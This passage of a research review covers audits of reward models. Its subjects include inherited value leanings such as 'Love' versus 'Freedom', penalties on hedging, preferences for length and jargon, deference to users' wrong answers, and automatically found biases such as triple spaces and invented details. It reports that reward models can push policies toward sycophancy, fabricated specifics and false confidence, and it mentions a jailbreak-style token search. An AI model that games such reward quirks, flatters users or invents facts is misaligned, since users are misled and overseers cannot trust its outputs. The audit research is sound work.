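| Words about | Ranked higher as "the best thing" by | Asked for "the worst thing" |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based models | Order reverses |
| Communion | Gemma-based models | Order reverses |
| Care | Gemma-based models | Order reverses |
| Fairness | Llama-based models | No clear difference |
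| Authority | Llama-based models | Order stays the same |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based models | Order stays the same |
| Sanctity | Gemma-based models | Order stays the same |

The reversals are important evidence that some scores depend on more than the word itself. Gemma-based models rank "friends" lower as the worst thing in the world, as one would expect if the scores reflect a judgment about friendship. If the models merely gave the word high scores, they would rank it higher there too. For authority, loyalty and sanctity there is no reversal, so a simple difference in how the models score those words would explain the results equally well.

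The differences in agency and communion had Cohen's *d* of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the two groups' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The groups therefore overlap heavily. If ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen result from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama-based models lean toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based ones. On average, the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33). The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

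Comparing these ten models is not enough to establish that the base model caused the difference. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while no Llama-based one has more than 8 billion. Several also share a developer or training data.

### Tracing the difference to the base model

Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models. They ranked the agency and communion nouns by their probability as the next token instead of by reward. They found the same pattern, including the reversal for negative questions, in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion). It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so it must predate any preference training of these models.

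They also used the formula that turns the difference between two policies into an implied reward. If Llama were the result of training Gemma against some reward model, which words would that reward model score highly? The raw formula gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, since a fall from one in a billion to one in a trillion is still a thousandfold change. To prevent this, they multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

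$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here *p* is the token's probability in Gemma and *q* its probability in Llama. A word that falls from 60% to 10% scores 0.35 × ln(1/6), or about −0.63, while the junk token scores almost exactly zero. To check the measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience". The measure ranked all ten words highest when the questions had the same format as in training.

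In the comparison from the small Gemma to the small Llama, the highest-scoring token for the "greatest thing ever" was "Freedom". The lowest was a formatting mark for bold text, and "Love" was second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models and trained both on the same preference pairs, in the same amounts and with the same settings. The pairs came either from Skywork's dataset of about 77,000 or from Unified Feedback, from which they took samples of 13,000 to 106,000. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a copy of each model and repeated the token search.

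In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. The Gemma-based model then moved agency words such as "choice" up its ranking, and the Llama-based model moved up communion words such as "families". The ranks settled after about a third of the training, but a gap remained. Across all runs, the choice of dataset made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to narrow it substantially. Since only the base model differed within each comparison, these experiments show that a reward model can inherit a value preference from its base model.

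The top of a list is also unreliable. At the end of the Skywork runs, the highest-scoring token was "Wonder" for the Gemma-based model and "groot" (Dutch for "great" or "large") for the Llama-based one, followed by "LOVE". The contrast between "Love" and "Freedom" no longer appeared at the top, although the difference across the whole word lists remained.

Training on 100,000 pairs does not always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. A third reward model, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, leaned even more toward communion than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others remained at 106,000 pairs, and during the Skywork run its gap from Llama seemed to widen, if anything. The Gemma-based and Llama-based GRM models also remained far apart, though their developers used more than 630,000 pairs. Their extra training on text generation may preserve the base model's leanings,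 but no experiment has separated this from other causes. The ten models studied did not include the second-generation Skywork models, which were trained on 26 million pairs, so the study doesn't show whether that much data would remove the gap.

### Scoring opinions

Survey answers are closer to ordinary conversation than single words are. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven older open reward models on 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, and on a second dataset of conversations. Each model scored every answer option for each survey question. Elle turned the scores into percentages by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum, then measured how far these percentages were from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

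The choice of reward model affected agreement more than the choice of group did. In the conversation dataset, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. But the order of the groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models agreed most with people from the American South and people with less formal education.

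This result is hard to interpret because the percentages depend on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model scores two options 0.02 apart, the method gives 50.5% and 49.5%. If it scores them 4 apart, the method gives 98% and 2%. If the public splits 55–45, the model with the smaller gap will look far more representative, even if both models favor the same option. A reward model with a narrow spread will also agree best with whichever groups divide most evenly, so several models might rank the groups similarly without sharing any opinion. By the formula in the previous section, reward models that rank responses identically would produce different policies if their scores had different spreads. Elle argues instead that only the ranking matters for training, so such models would produce the same policy.

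Elle also tested for stereotypes, and the results varied by reward model and by test. Beaver tended to choose the stereotyped answer on a question-answering test but showed no clear preference on a sentence-completion test. UltraRM did well on the first test and favored stereotypes on the second, so a label such as "biased" would describe neither model well.

### Telling the reward model about the user

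A reward model's preferences would matter less for personas if a description of the user could steer them. Elle tried three ways of adding one, including a short biography and an instruction to answer as a member of a group. The effects were modest (0.06 to 0.15, where 0.1 counts as small), and most reward models matched the target group better without the description.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with full-length answers. They built 288 user profiles by combining 18 sets of values, taken from respondents to the World Values Survey, with 16 sets of stylistic preferences. For questions such as "Should I believe in God?", GPT-4o wrote answers with opposing stances and rewrote each to be longer or shorter, warmer or colder, more or less confident, and harder or easier to read. Two reward models from Skywork and four general-purpose language models acting as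 judges had to pick the answer that suited the user.

With a full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best judge chose correctly about 75% of the time. The Skywork model built on Llama scored about 59%, and the one built on Qwen about 63%. Given only the user's values, the Qwen-based model scored about 52%, hardly better than a coin flip. The paper compares these results with an accuracy above 99% when a model is given only the relevant facts about the user. That figure is high partly because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 had chosen correctly under those conditions.

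When values and style conflicted and the instructions did not say which to prioritize, all six models followed style more often than values. This suggests that a policy trained against either Skywork model would get about the same reward for a given stance whatever the user believed. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, a 2026 paper, describes ordinary reward models as static once trained and proposes one that adapts to example preferences in its input.

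### From "Love" to a warm persona

Christian and colleagues (2026) say that the inherited bias appears in "downstream LLM behavior". As evidence, they count agency and communion words among the ten highest-scoring tokens, because they expect a trained policy to reflect these tokens most. But the trained policy also depends on what the reference policy was likely to write. The Gemma-based GRM scored "sonder" 4.219 and one form of "Love" 4.281. At β = 0.05, ideal training would multiply the odds of "Love" over "sonder" by only about 3.5. If the reference policy already wrote "Love" 10,000 times as often as "sonder", the trained policy would still very rarely write "sonder", despite its place near the top of the list.

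A policy built on Gemma could have inherited the answer "Love" from Gemma rather than learned it from a reward model. An appendix to the 2025 paper shows that all three sizes of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 give "Love" the highest probability of any token. A later section covers experiments on how the base model affects the policy.

Even a policy that learned to answer "Love" would not necessarily be warm, because the word lists measure an answer's topic and warmth is a manner of speaking. "Pair bonding in mammals involves oxytocin" is about love but is not warm, and an answer about freedom can be warm, as in "You've got this, go and see the world!" Inferring warmth from the word lists has some basis, since psychologists have connected communion with the warmth that people perceive in one another. Testing that inference would require scoring warm and cold versions of the same long answer.

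Ghate and colleagues compared warmer and colder versions of answers. Without any user profile, the models they tested leaned toward the colder version, though not all of them significantly. Most also favored answers that were longer and harder to read. One of the two trained reward models was built on Qwen 3, a later generation of the family that leaned most toward communion in the one-word tests. The comparison with those tests is not exact, because none of the models was built on Gemma and the rewriting instructions asked for an "extremely warm" version. One such answer, on belief in God, recommends "what makes your heart sing and your spirit soar". A reward model could score such gushing low and still score ordinary kindness highly.

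Christian and colleagues reply to the objection that one word is too little to judge a model by. In the 2025 paper, they also searched for longer answers with a method from jailbreaking research, in which a program repeatedly swaps single tokens in a text to raise its score. The best three-token answers to the "greatest thing" included "LOVE" and "LIFE" between formatting marks. A longer search for the "best thing ever" produced a jumble containing "authentic Love" and "Cheers friend!" that scored 9.68, more than twice the score of any single token. The 2026 paper cites these results as preliminary evidence that the one-word findings extend to longer texts.

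For this one reward model, "Cheers friend!" hints at a reward for warmth as well as for love as a topic. However, the published searches used only the small Gemma-based GRM, so they cannot show whether the contrast with Llama holds in longer answers. They also look for the most extreme text possible and find mostly ungrammatical text, which a policy held near its reference by a KL penalty would almost never write. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it is unclear how the reward models' behavior would interact with the policy and the penalty during training.

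Christian and colleagues have released the pairs of reward models that differ only in their base model. Other researchers could run a direct test by training one policy against each member of a pair and measuring how warm the two policies become.

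## Audits that compare responses differing in one trait

An auditor can test full-length answers by sampling a response to each of many prompts and having a language model rewrite each response with and without a trait, such as warmth or hedging. The average reward difference across these counterfactual pairs estimates the trait's isolated reward effect. This effect can have the opposite sign to the reward association, as in the earlier bullet-point example.

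### Averaging over edited pairs

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, write the effect of a trait as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\left[\,r(x, y_1^{i}) - r(x, y_0^{i})\,\right]$$

where *x* is a prompt, *i* numbers the pairs of responses to that prompt, *y*₁ has the trait and *y*₀ lacks it. The auditor averages over the pairs for each prompt, then over prompts.

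Here is a small audit of hedging with invented scores:

| Direct version | Reward | Hedged version | Reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ibuprofen reduces fever." | 3.1 | "Ibuprofen may reduce fever." | 2.2 | −0.9 |
| "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989." | 4.0 | "I believe the Berlin Wall probably fell in 1989." | 1.9 | −2.1 |
| "Your basil will die outdoors in October." | 1.2 | "Your basil will probably die outdoors in October." | 1.5 | +0.3 |

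The isolated reward effect is the average of the last column, −0.9. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size means a labeler would pick the hedged version about 29% of the time. But in the third row, where the hedge is justified, the reward model scores the hedged version higher.

Some studies instead report the share of pairs in which the version with the trait scores higher, here one in three. This makes reward models with different scales easy to compare, but it discards the size of the difference in scores.

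### What else an edit changes

A language model asked to change one thing in a text usually changes other things too. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1.0 to the answer "I beleive the Berlin Wall probly fell in 1989". A language model rewrites the answer to remove the hedge but also corrects the spelling, and the new version scores 4.0. The difference of 3.0 overstates the penalty for hedging, because 0.9 of it comes from the typos.

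*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting each response twice. The rewriter first removes the trait, then puts it back, and the auditor compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling and the rewriter's style, so these no longer affect the difference in reward.

To test the double-rewrite method, the researchers chose a trait that should not matter to a reward model, whether a movie review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with only the first rewrite would therefore wrongly suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. As the researchers added more typos, the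 estimates from single rewrites and from comparing the two groups of reviews without rewriting became more negative, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. The procedure costs about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

Double rewriting assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes a trait, and that the effect of those changes on the reward adds to the trait's own effect. Length often breaks the first assumption. If a rewriter adds warmth by including an apology, the response gets longer. The second rewrite removes the apology and shortens the response, so the estimated effect of warmth still includes the effect of length. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to keep the length and content roughly the same, and steered their search away from traits that would need major changes. An auditor can also measure the effect of adding a neutral sentence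 of the same length as the apology, and subtract it from the estimate.

Wang and colleagues rewrote responses with three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's style. Removing a trait is harder than adding it. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), AI judges rated rewrites from 1 to 10. With ordinary instructions, additions averaged about 9.4 and removals 8.0 or 8.4, depending on the judge. If a rewriter leaves traces of warmth in the "cold" version, the measured effect of warmth will be too small.

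Editing may also produce text that no policy would generate, and the score of that text would then not influence training. Reading a sample of the pairs catches the worst cases, and an auditor with access to the policy can calculate the probability it assigns to each version.

Finally, an audit's result depends on its prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model from Skywork-Reward-V2. The model favored only bold type over 512 varied prompts, but it also strongly favored lists over 64 requests for how-to guides.

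### How often reward models and people disagree

A reward model's preference for a trait is a flaw only if people don't share it, so Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed the same pairs of responses to reward models and to people. GPT-4o rewrote responses twice to vary one of five traits: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. The study used 100 questions for each trait, and the ones for sycophancy expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair. The four reward models, two from Skywork and two GRM models, had 2 to 27 billion parameters and shared a collection of training data.

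On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The results differed widely by trait:

- **Length:** The reward models chose the longer version 60% of the time and people 34%.
- **Jargon:** The reward models chose the more technical version 47.5% of the time and people 21%. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs.
- **Vagueness:** The reward models chose the vaguer version about 61% of the time, well above the human rate, and again disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs.
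- **Structure:** The reward models chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time. People did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only 13% of pairs.
- **Sycophancy:** People chose the more agreeable version about half the time and the reward models somewhat less often. They disagreed on 41% of pairs.

If the reward models' choices on jargon were unrelated to people's, the two would still disagree on about 48% of pairs, given how often each chose jargon. The observed rate was above 50%, so the reward models' choices on these pairs carried no useful information about what people preferred. For sycophancy, unrelated choices would differ on about 50% of pairs, so the observed 41% is slightly better than chance.

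People also disagreed with one another. The paper's agreement rates imply that all three judges agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, excluding ties and split votes. Some of the disagreement between reward models and the human majority is therefore due to noise in the human votes.

The edits for length may not have isolated length either. The paper's example of a longer response expands "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health" into a sentence that specifies jogging or cycling for 30 minutes a day and says that people "may experience" better heart function. This edit also adds facts, jargon and a hedge.

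General-purpose language models used as judges were much more sycophantic than the reward models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more agreeable version about 75–85% of the time. Replacing one of these four reward models with such a judge could therefore worsen flattery.

#### The link to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork data. When only one response had a list, labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. Yet when the edited pairs isolated jargon, people chose the version with jargon only 21% of the time. A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary responses often accompanies expertise, which labelers like. The data record only which response won, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon itself.

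Averaged over the five traits, the correlation between having more of the trait and winning was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. These correlations fit the explanation but can't establish it, because the four reward models share their data and may have other causes in common.

An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers took preference pairs in which neither response had a given trait, added the trait to the rejected response, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, and their RewardBench scores barely changed. A small amount of preference data can therefore change how a reward model scores vagueness and jargon. For length, disagreement fell by 3 points, well within the margin of error. For sycophancy, it rose from 41% to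 44%, also within the margin of error. This may be because the reward models already chose the agreeable version less often than people did, and the training pushed them further in that direction.

### Hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard early evidence on hedging. It used an open reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with a phrase of certainty such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged replies averaged −1.86. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies overstates the penalty for uncertainty, because phrases of certainty also lowered the score by 3.21. The gap of 2.68 between certain and uncertain phrases is a better estimate. The paper describes the responses as opening phrases such as "I think it's", which a policy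 would be unlikely to give as a complete answer.

The human labels behind this reward model tilted only slightly against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and labelers showed no corresponding preference for phrases of certainty. Zhou and colleagues also examined several policies, none of which had trained against this reward model. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the pretrained and fine-tuned models hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF expressed certainty more often than it hedged. Llama 2 changed in the same direction between its pretrained and chat versions, but the chat version had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

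Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, which score far higher on RewardBench 2. For hedging, they compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. The table includes their tests of length and sycophancy:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (percentage points) | Accuracy when the right answer is concise | Accuracy when it is verbose | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
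|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 9.4 | 50% | 84% | 63% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 79% | 68% | 43% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 85% | 71% | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 75% | 68% | 31% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 81% | 56% | 58% |

Accuracy here means how often the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. Hedging the right answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and the four newer models penalized it more than twice as heavily as the one Zhou and colleagues had tested. Hedging a wrong answer usually lowered its score too, although it ought to raise it. The Llama-based Skywork model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in only 1–10% of cases, depending on the question set. The one exception was the Allen Institute model on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers, where it scored the hedged version higher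 63% of the time.

This test used one fixed hedging phrase and did not compare it with a confident phrase of the same length. In a second test that avoids the difference in length, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the reward model favored higher confidence on the questions it could answer correctly. The correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect, so the reward models' preference for confidence depended only weakly on whether they could answer the question correctly.

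The researchers then edited the reward models' internal activations to remove the penalty for hedging. They averaged the activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference between the averages as the direction of hedging, and deleted that component before the model calculated the score. The average penalty fell to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on RewardBench 2 did not change. The corrected models mostly preferred hedged answers on questions they got wrong and direct answers on those they got right. The networks therefore contained some information about when hedging was appropriate, but a general penalty had overridden it.

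Reward models scored hedging and vagueness very differently, though the two are easy to confuse. "Exercise supports health and well-being," for example, is vague but expresses no doubt. If the results of Bharadwaj et al. and Fein et al. both hold for one reward model, it would reward a policy for sounding sure while making few specific claims. The studies used different reward models, so nobody has shown both results in the same one.

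### Length and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems to test the effect of length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote right solutions of about 171 words and wrong ones of about 184, then expanded the right ones to about 477. The OpenAssistant model did not distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it chose the long right ones 84% of the time, which looks like a preference for length rather than correctness. The newer models were 7 to 25 points less accurate when the right solution was long.

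Fein and colleagues conclude that developers who curated their data against long answers overcorrected. However, the rewriting may account for part of the drop in score. They instructed a small model to make the solutions at least two to three times longer, and they describe checking the answers before the expansion but not after it. Rambling or new mistakes in the longer solutions would also lower the score.

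Outside these edited pairs, the same four models gave higher scores to longer responses, with a correlation between length and reward of 0.27 to 0.47 across the responses in RewardBench 2. But that figure pools responses to different prompts. When the researchers sampled 64 responses to each prompt in another set, the correlation within prompts averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across all five reward models. For these models, differences in length among a policy's responses to the same prompt would therefore explain little of the variation in reward.

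Reber and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about several leading reward models of 2024. They found much larger effects of length when they compared long and short responses in existing datasets than when they used double rewriting, and they suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of the dataset comparisons. Developers had built one of these models to correct biases in another, including length bias. By the double-rewriting estimate, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may also have started to penalize complexity.

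To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues edited the prompt instead of the response. They took questions that the reward model answered correctly, added "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, and checked whether the model now scored that option higher. This happened at the rates shown in the table, 24% to 63%, when it should never happen. The rates also varied by subject, and the Llama-based Skywork model scored the user's wrong option higher on 12% of the questions with plausible wrong answers and 51% of the mathematics problems.

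The internal correction that worked for hedging failed here because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. The reward models apparently do not represent the two kinds of agreement separately enough for a simple edit to distinguish them. This test covers deference on facts. It does not measure how the models score flattery, because an answer such as "The answer is 12" contains no praise.

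### Model style and answer order

Reward models may also give higher rewards to responses in the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses by 24 models and calculated, for each of ten language models, how much more probability it assigned to each response than the other nine did. A response counts as written in Llama's style if Llama assigns it an unusually high probability compared with the others. For each reward model, the correlation between style and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual styles.

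This is an association, since no one edited the style. Responses in the style of a stronger model may simply be better. If the effect is real, the policy could pick up another model's whole manner, and no list of traits would reveal this influence on its persona.

The order of answer options matters less for personas. When a prompt listed several options, the OpenAssistant model favored the last and the others tended to favor the first. On mathematics problems posed in running text, the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy differed by 24 points depending on whether the right option came first or last. On another question set, its accuracy did not differ.

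### Labels instead of edits

Rewriting is not the only way to separate traits. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, left the responses as they were and used statistics. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the responses in about 160,000 preference pairs published by Anthropic for 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted a linear regression to the rewards:

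$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_{k} \beta_k\, f_k + \text{error}$$

Each *f*ₖ is 1 if the response has feature *k* and 0 if not, and α is a constant for each prompt. The coefficient β, called the *feature imprint*, estimates how much more reward a response with the feature gets than a response to the same prompt without it, if the other labeled features are equal.

The last condition separates an imprint from an isolated reward effect. A regression can hold constant only the traits that have been labeled. If hedged responses are often vague and vagueness is unlabeled, the imprint of hedging will include the reward for vagueness. A successful edit holds every other trait constant, labeled or not. However, the regression uses responses that language models actually wrote, so it avoids unrealistic edits. Its results are still specific to that dataset, since a new policy may combine the features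 differently.

Revel and colleagues compared two OpenAssistant reward models, one of which was trained on the Anthropic pairs as well as earlier data. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the model without the Anthropic data and 2.09 in the model with it, with rewards ranging from about −8 to 6. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. This comparison is the study's main strength, because flaws in the labels affect both models alike.

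The labels have other weaknesses. GPT-4 Turbo labeled 73% of pairs as having no overall difference in helpfulness and harmlessness, and some labels changed when another model assigned them. In a small test, the researchers also had a language model reword 1% of the pairs, and the reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen response became less positive in tone and by about 12% when the rejected one became more positive. A positive tone thus had a small effect of its own.

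In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on two sets of human preferences. They then used 84 labeled features, including length, emotion, politeness and sycophancy, to predict how well the models ranked unseen pairs of responses. The features explained 52% of the variation in one dataset and 38% in the other. Whether a response complied with the request mattered a great deal, but most of the sycophancy features made little difference. Because the regression predicts whether a reward model agrees with people, a trait that people and the reward model favor equally would look different in a regression on the reward itself.

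### The evidence for each trait

| Trait | Tests with edited text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Short factual answers, five reward models | All five penalize it, the newer ones more heavily |
| Verbosity | Open questions and mathematics, nine reward models in two studies | Rewarded in some tests and penalized in others |
| Flattery | Replies to opinions, four reward models | Chosen somewhat less often than people choose it |
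| Warmth | One comparison, with strongly warm versions | A slight lean toward the colder version |
| Moral commentary | None | Unknown |

The evidence on warmth comes from Ghate and colleagues' comparison of warmer and colder answers, described in the previous section. Their user profiles define the warm style as "warm, friendly responses with an encouraging and supportive tone", which combines friendliness with encouragement, and a reward model might score the two differently. Reber and colleagues found a larger effect of sentiment with double rewriting than without it, and Revel and colleagues found a reward for positive tone, but positive sentiment is not the same as warmth. "I'm so sorry, that sounds awful" is warm but negative, and an enthusiastic movie review can be positive without being warm toward anyone. Surface signs of friendliness do not seem to raise scores much either, since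 Wang and colleagues found no preference for emojis in the Skywork model.

The closest measurement of moral commentary is the imprint of harmlessness in *SEAL*, but a response such as "Place the mousetrap along the wall" can be harmless without moralizing. An auditor could easily test moral commentary directly by scoring that response alone, with "Do consider whether killing mice is right" added, and with a neutral sentence of the same length added instead, such as one about where to buy mousetraps. The difference in score between the two longer versions would separate the effect of the moral comment from the effect of length. Prompts about ordinary household tasks and about serious wrongdoing would need separate averages, since people may resent the comment in the first case and welcome it in the second.

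## Audits that put a reward model's preferences into words

An auditor who edits responses has to choose which trait to test first, so the audit cannot find a preference that nobody thought of. For example, a top-ranked open reward model often scores text higher when it has triple spaces between words, which few people would think to test. Newer methods use language models or statistics to propose traits as well as test them, and report the results as short English descriptions.

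### A search for biases

Wang and colleagues count a reward model as biased toward a trait if adding the trait raises the average reward across counterfactual pairs, but a judge that sees the same pairs chooses the version with the trait less than half the time. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic that stood in for human raters. The second condition excludes sensible preferences, such as a preference for code that runs.

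They studied the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. Because a preference may hold for only one kind of request, they searched 20 topics separately, including Python debugging and belief in conspiracy theories. Language models wrote the prompts for each topic, and the search then ran as follows:

1. Six open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
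2. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, with their scores, and lists features that distinguish high scores from low ones. The researchers do not mention reward model biases, so that it won't simply recite known ones. They also reverse the scores, so the model looks for the faults of "bad" answers that in fact scored highest. After merging similar proposals, they keep 64 candidates.
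3. A rewriter adds each candidate trait to a sample of answers. The reward model and the judge then compare the versions.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates that best combine a high reward with a low opinion from the judge, and a language model writes four variations on each. Testing and selection run five times in all, and the last round keeps 10 candidates.
5. The survivors face new prompts and three different rewriters, with a stricter statistical threshold to allow for the number of candidates. The researchers then remove duplicates and any trait that people would not mind.

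This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 met both conditions with at least two of the three rewriters. The table shows eight of those ten and two that failed, with the range across rewriters:

| Topic | Added trait | Change in reward | Judge chose it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% | Yes |
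| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% | Yes |
| Political opinions | Opening disclaimer: "As an AI, I provide objective analysis" | +1.2 to +1.3 | 36–41% | Yes |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% | Yes |
| Political opinions | Sentence on "what would change my view" | +1.7 to +3.1 | 33–59% | No |
| Conspiracy beliefs | Praise for vigilance as responsible skepticism | +0.2 to +1.1 | 9–36% | Yes |
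| Conspiracy beliefs | Referral to a mental health professional in case of distress | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% | Yes |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behavior to the platform or police | +0.6 to +2.1 | 12–33% | Yes |
| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that get people caught | +0.1 to +1.9 | 21–57% | Yes |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | +0.9 to +1.0 | 50% | No |

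The other two confirmed biases were for technical explanations in parentheses, in answers about consciousness, and for encouraging conspiracy believers to gather evidence.

Three of the seven failures were preferences the reward model really had but the judge did not clearly share or oppose. Adding "Hope this helps!" to an answer raised its reward by about 0.9, which gives it a 71% chance of beating the same answer without the phrase under the Bradley–Terry formula. A policy learns whatever raises its reward, whether or not a judge objects, so this preference matters as much for personas as a confirmed bias. It also suggests that the Skywork model rewards some surface friendliness, even though it showed no preference for emojis.

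Two other candidates failed because the reward model's preference was not consistent across rewriters. Long, multi-sentence bullets in lists of TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.37 with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others. The largest figure appears to come from GPT-5-mini, the only rewriter used during the search, so the search had probably found a quirk of that model's edits. The remaining two candidates did not reliably meet either condition.

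### Spaces, lists and invented details

The search found the triple-space bias by accident. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed the trait "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation on it, repeated words, lowered the reward by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. Without the rounds of variation, the search would have discarded the idea after the first test.

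Wang and colleagues then tested triple spaces on all 20 topics. The spaces raised the reward by 2.37 for conspiracy beliefs and 2.31 for questions about consciousness, but lowered it by 2.34 for explanations of science and 3.68 for workplace emails. The preference for lists is also specific to how-to guides, where it measures 2.30, compared with 0.02 over varied prompts. If a trait has opposite effects on different topics, a policy might learn to use it selectively, or the effects might partly cancel out.

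The unsourced quotations led the researchers to test for a broader bias. They wrote a new trait by hand, which was to include specific but subtly false details about an event that never happened. They told the rewriters not to change whether the answer complied with or refused the request. Adding the details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the answers with them only 15.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model penalizes hedging on correct answers. These results suggest that the reward model would push a policy toward sounding informed even when the policy has no information.

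### Unrequested advice

Three of the confirmed biases are relevant to moral commentary, which no study in the previous section tested directly. The disclaimer about objectivity, the referral to a mental health professional and the advice to report wrongdoing all add something the user did not ask for. None is itself an ethical judgment, although a checklist for reporting the user's own plan to the police comes close.

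However, the reward model may not be responding to their moral content. For the same unethical requests, it also gave higher scores to answers that described the mistakes that get people caught, which would help the wrongdoer. In the paper's examples, the original answer is often a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that." Almost any relevant sentence makes such an answer longer and more informative, so the model could be rewarding the added length or information. The neutral-sentence test from the mousetrap example would distinguish between these explanations.

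Whether a policy would acquire these traits also depends on how often it already shows them. Wang and colleagues found the praise for vigilance in 33% of the six models' unedited answers, the referral in 6%, the disclaimer in 0.4%, and triple spaces and the reporting checklist in none. If Δ/β were 2 for each trait, ideal training would raise the disclaimer to about 3% of answers and the praise to about 79%. The praise is thus the most likely of these traits to spread, although its effect on the reward is among the smallest.

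The paper warns that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text that shows them is too different from what the reference policy writes. An appendix gives an alternative definition based on the policy's own responses, much like the reward association, but the researchers did not use it because responses with a rare trait are hard to sample.

### Explaining one choice at a time

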